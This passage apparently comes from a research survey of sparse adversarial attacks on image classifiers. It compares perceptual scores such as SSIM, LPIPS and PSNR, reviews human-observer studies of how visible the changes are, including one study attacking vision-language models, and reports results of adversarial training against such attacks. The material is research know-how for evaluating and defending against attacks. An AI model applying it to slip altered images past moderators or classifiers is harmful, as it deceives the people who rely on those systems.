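| Texture | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.9999 |

On the larger image, even the dot on plain grey costs less than a thousandth of a point.

SSIM can also give a dot a higher score than faint noise with the same PSNR. The white dot on a 32 × 32 grey image has a PSNR of 36.1, as does noise that randomly moves every pixel up or down by 4/255. On a uniform image, the noise lowers the SSIM of every window to about 0.79, so the average is also about 0.79. The average for the dot is 0.94, because even a conspicuous dot affects only the 49 windows that contain it.

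For the same reason, SSIM penalises changes less when they lie close together. A second white dot far from the first doubles the loss in the average score. A second dot right beside the first increases the loss by only about a fifth, because most of the windows it affects already score close to zero. This may have helped XSPA's X-shaped attack, which scored better than a rival on SSIM but worse on PSNR.

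These numbers depend on the software. Some versions of SSIM use larger windows that give more weight to the centre, and some first convert colour images to greyscale, which can hide a colour change that leaves the brightness the same.

### LPIPS and DISTS

LPIPS replaces pixel values with the features of a trained network:

1. Run both images through the network and take the feature maps from several layers.
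2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of features to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's features from the other's, multiply by fitted weights, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

One common version uses AlexNet, whose first layer processes patches of 11 × 11 pixels spaced four pixels apart. A changed pixel falls in at most nine of these patches, out of 3,025 on a 224 × 224 image. The scaling in step 2 also limits how much each patch can contribute. Two lists of length 1 with no negative entries have a squared distance of at most 2, so the first layer can add no more than 18/3,025, or about 0.006, before weighting. On a CIFAR-10 image that hasn't been enlarged, the first layer has only 49 patches, so the same nine make up 18% of them.

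A dot can completely change the proportions of the features in a plain area, where the original features are weak, but it changes them less in texture, where other features are already active. LPIPS should therefore be more sensitive to dots on plain backgrounds, as SSIM is, although the exact response depends on the network.

Later layers complicate this, because each of their positions covers a larger part of the image. In the one-pixel experiments, the effect of a well-chosen pixel could spread over more than a quarter of a classifier's last feature map. An attack chooses pixels that disturb the attacked network's features. If the network inside LPIPS reacts similarly, LPIPS could rate an adversarial dot as a larger change than an ordinary dot of the same colour, even if the two look equally conspicuous.

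DISTS averages earlier, before it compares the two images. It computes the mean, variance and covariance over the whole of each feature map and over the image itself. If one pixel at the mean value changes by 0.5 in a 224 × 224 image with a standard deviation of 0.2, the structure term for the image itself falls only from 1 to 0.99994, whether the pixel lies in sky or in fur. The changed pixel can still affect the score through the network's features, but DISTS averages those over whole maps too.

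### Scores at different caps

The cap sweep by Shirian and colleagues provides the most detailed recent results. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ1 budget of 20, they computed LPIPS and DISTS for three attacks without a cap and with the cap that the 95% rule selected. The success rates differ slightly from those in the main sweep.

| Attack | Cap | Success, uncapped → capped | Median LPIPS, uncapped → capped | Median DISTS, uncapped → capped |
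|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-ℓ1 | 4/255 | 89.4% → 85.5% | 0.0155 → 0.0049 | 0.0194 → 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6% → 83.7% | 0.0098 → 0.0073 | 0.0126 → 0.0104 |
| FMN-ℓ1 | 8/255 | 90.1% → 88.6% | 0.0041 → 0.0025 | 0.0065 → 0.0044 |

Capping lowered LPIPS by 68%, 26% and 38%, in the order of the table, and lowered DISTS by slightly less each time. By both scores, many small changes left the image closer to the original than fewer large ones.

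Shirian and colleagues tested whether capped attacks score better only because they fail on the images that need the most visible changes. They compared scores on images where each attack succeeded both with and without the cap. Both scores were still lower with the cap for all three attacks, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences excluded zero. Halving the caps lowered the scores further, but the success rates were 7 to 11 percentage points below the uncapped rates.

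The check doesn't match the total size of the change, so a difference in size could explain part of the improvement. Even at the same ℓ1 size, the capped attacks would have higher PSNR, because the squared ℓ2 size is then inversely proportional to effective support. The roughly eightfold rise in effective support in APGD-ℓ1's matched ImageNet test therefore corresponds to a PSNR gain of about 9 decibels.

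The choice of attack mattered as much as the cap. FMN-ℓ1 without a cap had lower scores than APGD-ℓ1 with one, probably because FMN-ℓ1 minimises the size of the change. Shirian and colleagues claim only that the measured distance is lower, not that people would fail to notice the changes.

Imtiaz and colleagues vary SAIF's limits on the number of changed coordinates and the size of each change, which together determine the lowest PSNR the attack can have. For the settings that gave about 90% success on Inception-v3, this minimum is 37.3 decibels with 50 uncapped coordinates, 42.4 with 100 coordinates capped at 100 grey levels, and 52.4 with 1,000 capped at 10. If SAIF's success rates hold up, an attacker can raise the minimum PSNR by 15 decibels with almost no loss of success by changing 20 times as many coordinates, each by at most 10 grey levels.

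In the 2022 version of their paper, Imtiaz and colleagues compared SAIF with its rivals by eye. They let every attack change 600 coordinates, with no cap on the size of each change. In the three photographs they show, the rivals' changes are conspicuous around a leopard's face and along the outlines of a forklift and an albatross, while SAIF's images look almost identical to the originals. The 600-coordinate limit guarantees only 26.5 decibels, so image quality can still differ widely between attacks, but three photographs are too few to measure those differences.

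In *SPARC*, Ho, Nguyen and Le (2026) also call their changes visually subtle, based on example pictures and a small ℓ2 size. Their black-box attack shifts whole superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. On an ImageNet Inception-v3, the untargeted version succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average ℓ2 size of 2.62, and the targeted version succeeded on 65.7% with an average of 0.48. For 299 × 299 images, these sizes correspond to PSNRs of roughly 46 and 61.

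The targeted attack is harder but makes the smaller change, which is odd because any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. Either the untargeted version changes far more than it needs to, or the targeted average excludes the difficult images. The PSNR of 61 is therefore weak evidence that requiring a particular wrong class does not reduce image quality.

### When scores disagree

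Two scores can rank the same attacks in very different orders. *DASH* (2026), which presents a method for combining existing attacks, gives an example. The attacks don't aim for sparsity, but the example is still relevant because the disagreement is between the scores. FID, the last score in the table, compares the features of a whole set of attacked images with those of the originals.

| Attack | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
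|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 0.976 | 0.0081 | 24.1 |
| Square | 0.965 | 0.0105 | 31.4 |
| Sign Hunter | 0.962 | 0.0177 | 28.7 |
| RayS | 0.952 | 0.0271 | 32.2 |
| Sign Flip | 0.927 | 0.0034 | 63.6 |

Sign Flip ranks worst of the five attacks on SSIM and FID but best on LPIPS, while SSIM and LPIPS rank the other four in the same order. A paper that reported only one of these scores could therefore present Sign Flip as either the most or the least damaging attack, depending on the score.

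Similar scores can also be misleading. *Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (2023) shows two attacked images with almost the same PSNR, one of which is visibly noisier.

Agreement between scores is reassuring only if they measure different things. In the cap sweep, LPIPS and DISTS ranked the three attacks in the same order with and without caps, but both scores rely on network features, so they may miss the same changes. *IAP* (2025), which studies attacks that change a patch of the image, uses a wider selection of scores that includes SSIM, LPIPS and SRE. SRE is similar to PSNR but measures error relative to the image's brightness, so the same dot counts for more in a dark photograph than in a bright one.

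Comparing different kinds of attack is even harder. Bezirganyan (2023) tested whether LPIPS could be used to compare attacks with an ℓp limit to Wasserstein attacks, whose limit depends on how far brightness moves across the image, and concluded that it could not. Sparse and dense changes also differ in kind, so a difference in their LPIPS scores needs separate confirmation.

### When the scores are useful

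These scores have strong practical advantages that example pictures hand-picked by researchers lack. Anyone with the same images and software can reproduce the scores, and computing them for thousands of images takes little effort. They also work well for narrow comparisons, such as the same attack on the same photographs with and without a cap, because image size and content stay fixed.

An attack can also optimise a score directly. *Multi-layer noise reshaping* starts with the noise from an ordinary dense attack and reshapes it to improve image quality while keeping the attack successful. Duhme and colleagues cite methods that combine several attacks with SSIM or LPIPS as evidence that doing so improves perceptual quality. But a good result on the score that an attack optimises mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The changes may be more visible than the score indicates, so the attack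 needs testing with a different score or with human observers.

The more basic objection for sparse attacks is that the average score over an image can be high even when one spot is badly damaged. Researchers could reduce this problem with almost no extra computation by also reporting the lowest SSIM of any window, which the software already calculates. For the white dot on even grey, the lowest SSIM is 0.15 on both the small and the large image, whereas the average rises from 0.939 on the small image to 0.9991 on the large one.

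## Experiments with human observers

Automatic scores can only estimate how visible an attack is, so several research teams have tested visibility on people. Their results are easy to misread because "perceptible" can mean three different things:

- Noticing a change: an observer who can compare the altered image with the original sees a difference.
- Recognising tampering: an observer who doesn't have the original suspects that someone has altered the image.
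- Misreading the content: an observer names the wrong object.

Suppose an attack turns one pixel white in a photograph of an airplane. Someone who switches between the original and the altered version may notice the dot at once, while someone who sees only the altered version may take it for dust on the lens. Both still see an airplane. By contrast, when a few extra pen strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, people read the wrong digit without suspecting tampering.

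Moderators who check uploaded pictures never see the originals, so an attacker has to avoid obvious signs of tampering to get past them. If people also see a different object in the altered image, the classifier's new answer may be correct, in which case the attack hasn't fooled it. The strictest test is whether people notice the change when the original is beside it. A change that passes this test should also show no obvious signs of tampering and should not make people see a different object.

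Researchers who design attacks have often skipped tests with human observers. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured the size of their changes with an ℓp norm. Of those, about 20% assumed without evidence that such norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

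### Measuring the smallest noticeable change

Sen and colleagues measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change at which an observer reports that an image differs from the original. They prepared ten patterns of change for each of three 299 × 299 pixel photographs, which showed a panda, a macaw and a cat. Two patterns came from dense attacks on the classifier Inception-v3, one using the fast gradient sign method and the other using projected gradient descent.

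In the other eight patterns, every selected coordinate moves by the same number of grey levels. It moves up if its value starts below 128 and down otherwise, so it always has room to move by 128. Each trial went as follows:

1. The observer sees the original photograph, without knowing what kind of change to expect.
2. Pressing the right arrow key strengthens the change by one step, and pressing the left arrow key weakens it. The observer can go all the way back to the original at any time.
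3. The observer submits the image as soon as it looks different, or gives up if no difference is visible at 128 levels.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person completed 34 trials. Four of these were attention checks, in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. They kept only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that point in all four checks.

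The table gives median thresholds in grey levels for the eight uniform patterns. A dash marks a median that the paper shows only in a chart.

| What changes | Pixels | Coordinates | Panda | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red channel of the centre pixel | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Red channel of one random pixel | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Red channel of scattered pixels | 288 | 288 | 57.5 | 62 |
| Red channel of pixels around the eyes | 288 | 288 | – | 37 |
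| All channels of scattered pixels | 96 | 288 | 31 | – |
| All channels in an 8 × 12 rectangle | 96 | 288 | – | 35 |
| All channels in a 101 × 101 square | 10,201 | 30,603 | 6 | 12 |
| All channels of the whole image | 89,401 | 268,203 | 9.5 | – |

Many observers never noticed the single changed coordinate, even at the maximum of 128 levels.

### Why no pixel count works as a threshold

Observers missed a change to 288 coordinates when the steps were small but saw it when they were large. Visibility therefore depends on the size of each change, and no fixed number of changed coordinates marks its limit.

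The results also show that a change to fewer pixels can be easier to see. Judging by the medians for the panda, a typical observer would miss a change of 5 levels to every pixel in the photograph but notice a change of 40 levels to 96 scattered pixels.

The visibility of the changes also depends on their position, so a limit on both their number and size isn't enough either. On the cat, the median threshold for 288 red values was 62 levels when they were scattered and 37 when they were around the eyes. At 50 levels, a typical observer would therefore see the changes around the eyes but miss the scattered ones. Sen and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the eyes. Croce and Hein's σ-map couldn't account for this, since it depends only on how much the neighbouring pixels vary.

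Colour also affects how visible a change is. On the panda image, changing only the red channel of 288 scattered pixels became noticeable at 57.5 levels, while changing all three channels of 96 scattered pixels became noticeable at 31, although both patterns change 288 coordinates. Brightness probably explains part of the difference. A common formula gives red about 30% of the weight in a pixel's brightness, so changing red by 57.5 levels changes the brightness by only about 17 levels, while changing all three channels by 31 levels changes it by 31.

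These comparisons rule out more than a pixel count. If s coordinates each change by a levels, the ℓp size of the change is

a · s^(1/p).

Two patterns with the same s therefore have the same ℓp size, for any p, only if they also have the same a. Thresholds of 62 and 37 levels for 288 coordinates correspond to different ℓp sizes, as do thresholds of 57.5 and 31. Sen and colleagues compared the full sets of thresholds with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can include the people who gave up. The differences were far too large to be plausibly due to chance (p-values of about 0.00001 for the cat and 0.0002 for the panda).

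### Why the ℓ3 size fitted best

No ℓp size fits exactly, but the formula shows why a p of around 3 fits fairly closely. The 101 × 101 square has 106 times as many coordinates as the 8 × 12 rectangle. If visibility depended only on the ℓ1 size, the threshold would fall by a factor of 106 from the rectangle to the square. The factor would be 10 for the ℓ2 size and 4.7 for the ℓ3 size, and the threshold wouldn't change for the ℓ∞ size. On the cat, it fell from 35 levels to 12, a factor of 2.9, which is between the predictions for ℓ3 and ℓ∞.

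For scattered changes on the panda, the ℓ3 size predicts the threshold better than the ℓ2 size. The threshold was 31 levels when all channels of 96 random pixels changed. For the fast gradient sign method, which changes nearly every coordinate by the same amount, the median total change works out to about 4 levels per coordinate. That is lower by a factor of about 8, compared with predicted factors of 10 for the ℓ3 size and 31 for the ℓ2 size.

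But no such formula can explain another result from the panda image. Observers noticed a change to the central square at 6 levels and a change to the whole image only at 9.5, although the whole image contains almost nine times as many coordinates. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square, which is absent when the whole image changes, stood out against the black and white fur.

To rank the measures, they divided the size of each just-noticeable change by the size of the original image, measured as its distance from an all-black picture. A perfect measure would give the same result every time, so they looked for the one with the smallest standard deviation. This was the ℓ3 size, but its values still varied considerably from pattern to pattern.

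This ranking is weaker evidence than the tests that rule out each measure. If a measure's values for just-noticeable changes are all tiny compared with the original image, their standard deviation is small even if some values are many times larger than others. The calculation also leaves out the people who gave up, which removes most of the information about single coordinates.

If the ℓ3 size is a reasonable approximation of visibility, an attacker could do more damage at the same visibility by spreading the change over more coordinates. Changing eight times as many coordinates by half as much leaves the ℓ3 size the same, but in a linear classifier with equal weights it makes the effect on the score gap four times as large. Unequal weights reduce this advantage.

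### SSIM and network features

Sen and colleagues also tested measures that don't depend on an ℓp norm, including SSIM, which they computed with equally weighted windows of 7 × 7 pixels. They compared the SSIM scores of two just-noticeable changes to the panda image, the uniform change to the whole image and the noise from the fast gradient sign method. The scores were clearly different, although they should have been about the same if SSIM matched perception. A likely reason is that a uniform change leaves most of the local pattern intact, while fine noise disrupts it.

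The network features came from the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, which represents an image with 2,048 numbers. For the macaw image, the just-noticeable version of 288 scattered red changes had a median distance of 1.8 from the original. For projected gradient descent, the median was 13.6, although observers had judged both changes just noticeable.

The attack targeted Inception-v3 itself, so it was bound to disturb that network's features more than a random pattern would. LPIPS may have the same problem, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

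Sen and colleagues also rejected earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For the cat image, the distance was much larger for a just-noticeable change to the whole image than for one to the small rectangle.

### From test patterns to sparse attacks

None of the sparse patterns was adversarial. Sen and colleagues chose the positions at random or by hand, whereas a real attack uses the positions and colours that affect the classifier most. Those pixels could be easier or harder to see than random ones. The thresholds also come from only three photographs, all of animals.

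The single-coordinate result is particularly easy to overinterpret. The observers who gave up had missed a change of at most 128 levels in the red channel of one pixel. A typical one-pixel attack changes all three channels, each by up to 255 levels.

The ℓ3 approximation gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On the cat, the threshold for the 8 × 12 rectangle corresponds to an ℓ3 size of about 231. Changing one red value by 128 levels is well below this, but changing a pixel from black to white has an ℓ3 size of 368. The approximation therefore predicts that most people will miss the red change but notice the white dot. The fit is too poor to give an exact limit, but the experiment doesn't show that one-pixel attacks are invisible.

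Observers could also look back at the original as often as they liked, and they knew that the picture would change. Someone who sees only the altered image would probably notice only stronger changes, so the thresholds likely understate how much change an ordinary viewer would miss. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may have no original for comparison.

### When people misread the image

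In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether people still name the right object after an image is changed by a limited amount, measured in ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Each of the 399 participants labelled 25 images by choosing from ten classes. One group saw the original images, a second saw attacks meant to fool only the classifier, and a third saw changes of similar size meant to mislead people too. No participant saw two versions of the same image side by side.

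The ℓ0 test used 75 MNIST digits and the sparse attack JSMA, which could change at most 15% of the pixels. JSMA fooled the classifier on 68 of the digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average, or about 38 of 784. For the misleading version, a member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, checking the classifier's answer and trying to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35.

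The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

| Limit on the change | Dataset | Original images | Attack on the classifier only | Changes meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: about 5% of the pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 size of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ size of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The two ℓ0 results differ greatly, even though the hand-edited digits had slightly fewer changed pixels. Limiting the number of changed pixels therefore doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its meaning, which depends on whether those pixels form part of a convincing new digit.

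People's mistakes also differed between the digits and the photographs. Those who saw the hand-edited digits were almost as sure of their labels as those who saw the originals (average confidence 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47). For the misleading CIFAR-10 photographs, average confidence fell to about 3. The edited digits looked like other digits, whereas the distorted photographs were probably hard to recognise.

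Sharif and colleagues found no established ℓ2 limit for invisible changes and chose 6 by experiment. This limit was very loose, about 16 times the average ℓ2 size of the changes made by the untargeted homotopy attack on the same dataset. Their results show that such a limit is too generous, but not that the much smaller changes in newer attacks alter what people see.

The 97% for JSMA is one of the few results from people who looked at a real sparse attack. It shows that the digits remained readable, but not that people overlooked the changed pixels. Nobody asked about those pixels, and a reader can recognise a 7 even with white specks around it. Sharif and colleagues say that determining whether an attack is inconspicuous requires a separate measurement. Sen and colleagues make the related criticism that people can notice a small change in a normal-sized photograph well before they would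 give it a different label.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, produced misleading digits automatically. They wanted to find the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, an image that people label differently after the change while the classifier keeps its old answer. The ℓ0 version works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and search the training images for a different digit that matches it closely. The search may rotate, shift, shear or resize the training images.
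2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the full range, and group them into clusters.
3. Apply different combinations of these clusters to the original digit.
4. Use a generative network, which has learned what each digit looks like, to select a version that looks like a plausible new digit.

The ℓ0 attack changed a median of 25 pixels, or 3.2% of the image. A separate ℓ∞ version blended the digit with one from another class, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. Their most common label differed from the original for 55% of the ℓ0 images and 21% of the ℓ∞ images.

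Under a stricter rule that required 70% of the people to agree on a label, 48 of the 100 ℓ0 images had a new label, 34 kept the old one, and 18 had no agreed label. Everyone labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits correctly, so careless labelling doesn't explain the disagreement.

Jacobsen and colleagues then compared the classifiers' answers with the new human labels on the successful ℓ0 images. An ordinary classifier matched the human labels on 54% of them, while one designed to resist ℓ0 attacks matched on only 38%. If a classifier's answer stays the same whenever 25 pixels change, it will be wrong when those pixels form the stroke that turns one digit into another.

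Both teams' ℓ0 results depend on the simplicity of MNIST. A digit is a few strokes on a plain background, and changing 25 pixels is enough to add or remove a stroke. In a 224 × 224 photograph, 25 pixels are only 0.05% of the image and could hardly turn a panda into a different animal. For sparse attacks on photographs, misreading is therefore much less of a concern than noticing or tampering.

### Recognising tampering in dense and patch attacks

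Recent studies have mostly shown people images without saying which ones are altered. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used images from a dense attack on vision-language models. Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each as perturbed or clean. With a perturbation cap of 16/255, they correctly labelled 42% of the attacked images and 98% of the clean ones. With a cap of 8/255, the figures were 27.4% and 93.1%.

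Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the attacked images passed as clean at the higher cap, 16/255. But participants rarely flagged clean images. If half the images had been attacked, about 95% of the flags would have been correct at 16/255 and 80% at 8/255. The changes were visible in many images, and participants seem to have flagged an image only when they were fairly sure.

Other studies, such as *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), found much higher detection rates. Its results are tentative because it had only eight participants, who judged single images from four attacks. They detected 88.5% and 80.8% of the images from two attacks that change pixels directly, but only 43% of those from a third, DiffAttack. They wrongly flagged 8.5% of the clean images.

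In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers looked for noise in photographs of faces. With changes capped at 16/255, they identified the altered image 88.3% of the time, about twice the rate that Zhao and colleagues report for the same cap. Smooth skin may make noise easier to see, but differences in the tasks and attacks may also explain part of the gap.

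Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks at the same magnitude cap, 16/255, which removes some of these differences. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and 30% and 32% from two versions of the researchers' own attack. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these percentages rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect them. Even so, the ranking shows that attacks with the same cap can differ greatly in visibility.

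The closest recent comparison to a sparse attack comes from *IAP*, which changes a single patch of the image, placed where the change is hard to see. In the experiment, 28 people viewed pairs of clean and attacked images and could choose the left image, the right image, "both clean" or "both adversarial". They correctly identified 4.2% of the images from the *IAP* attack and 94.5% of those from an ordinary patch attack.

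All 28 observers had a background in machine learning and most knew about adversarial examples, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the low rate. The result suggests that an attack confined to a small part of an image can escape attention if it controls where and how the pixels change. But the 4.2% can't be taken as an estimate for sparse attacks, because a patch contains many neighbouring pixels that can change smoothly together, while a typical sparse attack leaves isolated dots.

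### Testing sparse attacks on people

JSMA is the only attack in these studies that aims to change few pixels, and Sharif and colleagues tested only whether people could still read the digits. A direct test of whether people notice tampering could adapt the protocol of *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks that have no limit on the size of the change. Each participant rates how modified 106 images look: 50 real photographs, 50 images from the attack and six attention checks. The researchers exclude anyone who fails two or more checks.

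An experiment with human observers would need to test sparse attacks under several limits on how many pixels can change and by how much. The attack success rate should be similar at each setting so that failures on difficult images don't bias the comparison. Some of the unattacked photographs should contain dust or faulty pixels. If people flag these as often as the attacked images, they can see the dots but can't tell an attack from a camera fault.

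## Tests on defended classifiers

A defence can force an attacker to change more pixels, make large changes less useful, or flag an altered image. Defences that work well against a few extreme pixels often work poorly against many small changes, so how much a limit on the number or size of changes hinders an attacker depends on the defence.

### Training against one kind of attack

In adversarial training, an attack alters the training images and the network learns to classify the results correctly. Croce and Hein trained a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network in five ways. They trained one version only on unaltered images, two against dense attacks of limited ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size, and one against PGD₀, which could change 20 pixels to any colour (ℓ0 training). They trained the last against σ-PGD with 120 pixels, which uses the σ-map to keep changes small and out of uniform areas.

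They then attacked 500 test images in two ways. The attacker could either give 10 pixels any colour or change 100 pixels within the limits of the σ-map. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | CornerSearch, 10 free pixels | PGD₀, 10 free pixels | σ-PGD, 100 limited pixels | σ-CornerSearch, 100 limited pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 27.6 | 52.4 |
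| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 79.9 | 10.8 | 22.6 | 50.4 | 63.6 |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 80.4 | 13.8 | 25.4 | 53.2 | 66.0 |
| Against PGD₀ | 82.3 | 46.0 | 54.8 | 34.6 | 58.2 |
| Against σ-PGD | 76.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 62.8 | 67.6 |

The better defence depends on whether the attacker has to keep the changes hard to see. Under CornerSearch, classifiers with ℓ0 training still labelled 46.0% of images correctly, compared with 10.8% for ℓ∞ training. Under σ-PGD, which keeps its changes hard to see, ℓ∞ training did better, with 50.4% compared with 34.6% for ℓ0 training.

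The five-coordinate linear classifier may explain this result. Evening out its weights weakened an attack on a few coordinates but not a dense one. Training against PGD₀ may have a similar effect on a deep network, which would give it little protection against small changes to 100 pixels.

Training against σ-PGD gave the best protection against restricted changes but almost none against unrestricted ones. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images the most, by about 12 percentage points.

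The effect of ℓ∞ training is less clear in tests with SparseFool. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the attack changed a median of 1.27% of the pixels, or about 13. On a version trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the median nearly doubled to 2.44%, or about 25 pixels, but clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 82.2%. In Croce and Hein's test with 10 free pixels, robust accuracy under SparseFool was almost the same for the ordinary and the ℓ∞-trained network (57.0% and 57.6%), although it differed under CornerSearch.

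On MNIST, SparseFool greatly overestimated the robustness of the ℓ∞-trained network. With 15 pixels to change freely, it left that network with 96.0% robust accuracy and PGD₀ left it with 60.0%, compared with 41.2% and 3.6% for the ordinary network. But CornerSearch fooled the ℓ∞-trained network on every image, while the ordinary network still got 9.2% right. The cause is probably gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient a poor guide for the attacker without removing the network's weak points. Black-box attacks like CornerSearch can still find those weak points because they don't use the gradient.

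### Training against Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, repeated this kind of test on CIFAR-10 with 20 free pixels and stronger attacks. They also trained two networks against Sparse-PGD, using 20 attack steps per batch of images and a budget of 120 pixels, six times the test budget. They trained one of them with TRADES, which also penalises differences between the network's probabilities for the original and attacked images.

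The table again shows the percentage of images classified correctly. Sparse-AutoAttack's three runs are the two versions of Sparse-PGD and the black-box attack Sparse-RS.

| Training | No attack | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks (four networks) | 84.6–92.4 | 21.4–29.3 | 6.1–8.5 | 5.3–6.7 |
| Against ℓ2 attacks (four networks) | 89.8–95.2 | 17.2–31.8 | 10.5–18.8 | 4.9–14.1 |
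| Against ℓ1 attacks (two networks) | 76.2–80.7 | 37.1–39.8 | 24.6–25.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| Against PGD₀ | 77.5 | 56.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Against PGD₀, with TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 84.5 | 78.0 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Against Sparse-PGD, with TRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Training against PGD₀ protects mainly against PGD₀. The two networks trained this way kept 56% and 61% robust accuracy under that attack but less than 5% under sparse-AutoAttack, lower than any of the networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks. Much of the 46.0% accuracy that remained under CornerSearch in 2019 was therefore due to the small budget and the limits of CornerSearch.

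Training against Sparse-PGD with TRADES did much better and lowered clean accuracy by only about four points. However, Sparse-PGD alone left this network with more than 81% robust accuracy, so the result depends heavily on Sparse-RS, which caused nearly all the loss of accuracy under attack. Zhong and Liu attribute the difference between the attacks to gradient masking and note that Sparse-RS was still finding new successes after 10,000 steps.

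The tests also covered larger images. On ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes, the attacker could change 200 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. Robust accuracy was 61.2% for a network trained against Sparse-PGD, 1.8% for one trained against PGD₀ and zero for an ordinary one. On traffic signs, where the attacker could change 600 pixels, training against Sparse-PGD raised robust accuracy from 0.3% to 85.4% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

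### Patches that fit the same pixel budget

Another experiment by Zhong and Liu shows that 61% is too high an estimate of robust accuracy against 200 changed pixels. They attacked the same networks with changes confined to square patches.

| Network, trained against scattered pixels | Permitted change | Most pixels changed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with TRADES | Scattered pixels | 20 | 61.7% |
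| CIFAR-10, with TRADES | Two patches of 3 × 3 | 18 | 46.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | Scattered pixels | 200 | 61.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Two patches of 10 × 10 | 200 | 10.0% |

Zhong and Liu treat this as evidence that adversarial training protects poorly against unfamiliar kinds of change. But the patches also fit within the original pixel budgets. Two 3 × 3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so an attacker allowed to change 20 pixels may change them too. If both tests used the same images, an ideal attacker would reduce robust accuracy to at most 46.7% for the CIFAR-10 network and at most 10.0% for the ImageNet-100 network.

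Sparse-AutoAttack must therefore have missed many successful changes to neighbouring pixels, perhaps because a search that picks pixels one by one rarely tries changing a whole block at once. Training directly against patches raised robust accuracy against two patches by about 26 points on both datasets, to 72.3% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on ImageNet-100.

### Faster training

Running 20 attack steps for every batch makes training slow. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried using one. Reducing the number of steps with no other change lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels from 36.2% to zero without TRADES, and from 61.7% to 31.0% with it.

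The network without TRADES had learned to resist only the one-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. It classified 90.4% of images correctly under that attack, more than the 77.5% it got right with no attack. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues kept the pixels the one-step attack chose and scaled the changes down by various amounts. Accuracy never fell below 69%, although sparse-AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. They conclude that the one-step attack chooses the wrong positions, so adjusting the size of its changes doesn't help.

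Choosing which pixels to change also makes training unstable. A small adjustment to the network can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging one, so the loss jumps. The Fast-LS-ℓ0 method smooths these jumps by replacing all-or-nothing labels with probabilities, balancing the loss on attacked images against the loss on clean ones, and adding random noise to the training images.

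| Training on CIFAR-10 | Attack steps | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, with TRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| The same, with smoothed labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-ℓ0 | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-ℓ0 comes within 2.5 points of the most robust network's robust accuracy in less than a sixth of the training time. Compared with the 20-step TRADES network, it has 1.3 points more robust accuracy but 7.3 points less clean accuracy, which makes it a worse choice for a classifier that rarely faces attacks.

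The robust accuracy of Fast-LS-ℓ0 depends less on a single attack. The two versions of Sparse-PGD left 67.2% and 67.7%, close to the 65.4% with Sparse-RS, so gradient masking seems to be weaker. But these attacks all scatter the pixels they change, and patches might lower the accuracy here too.

### Filtering out isolated pixels

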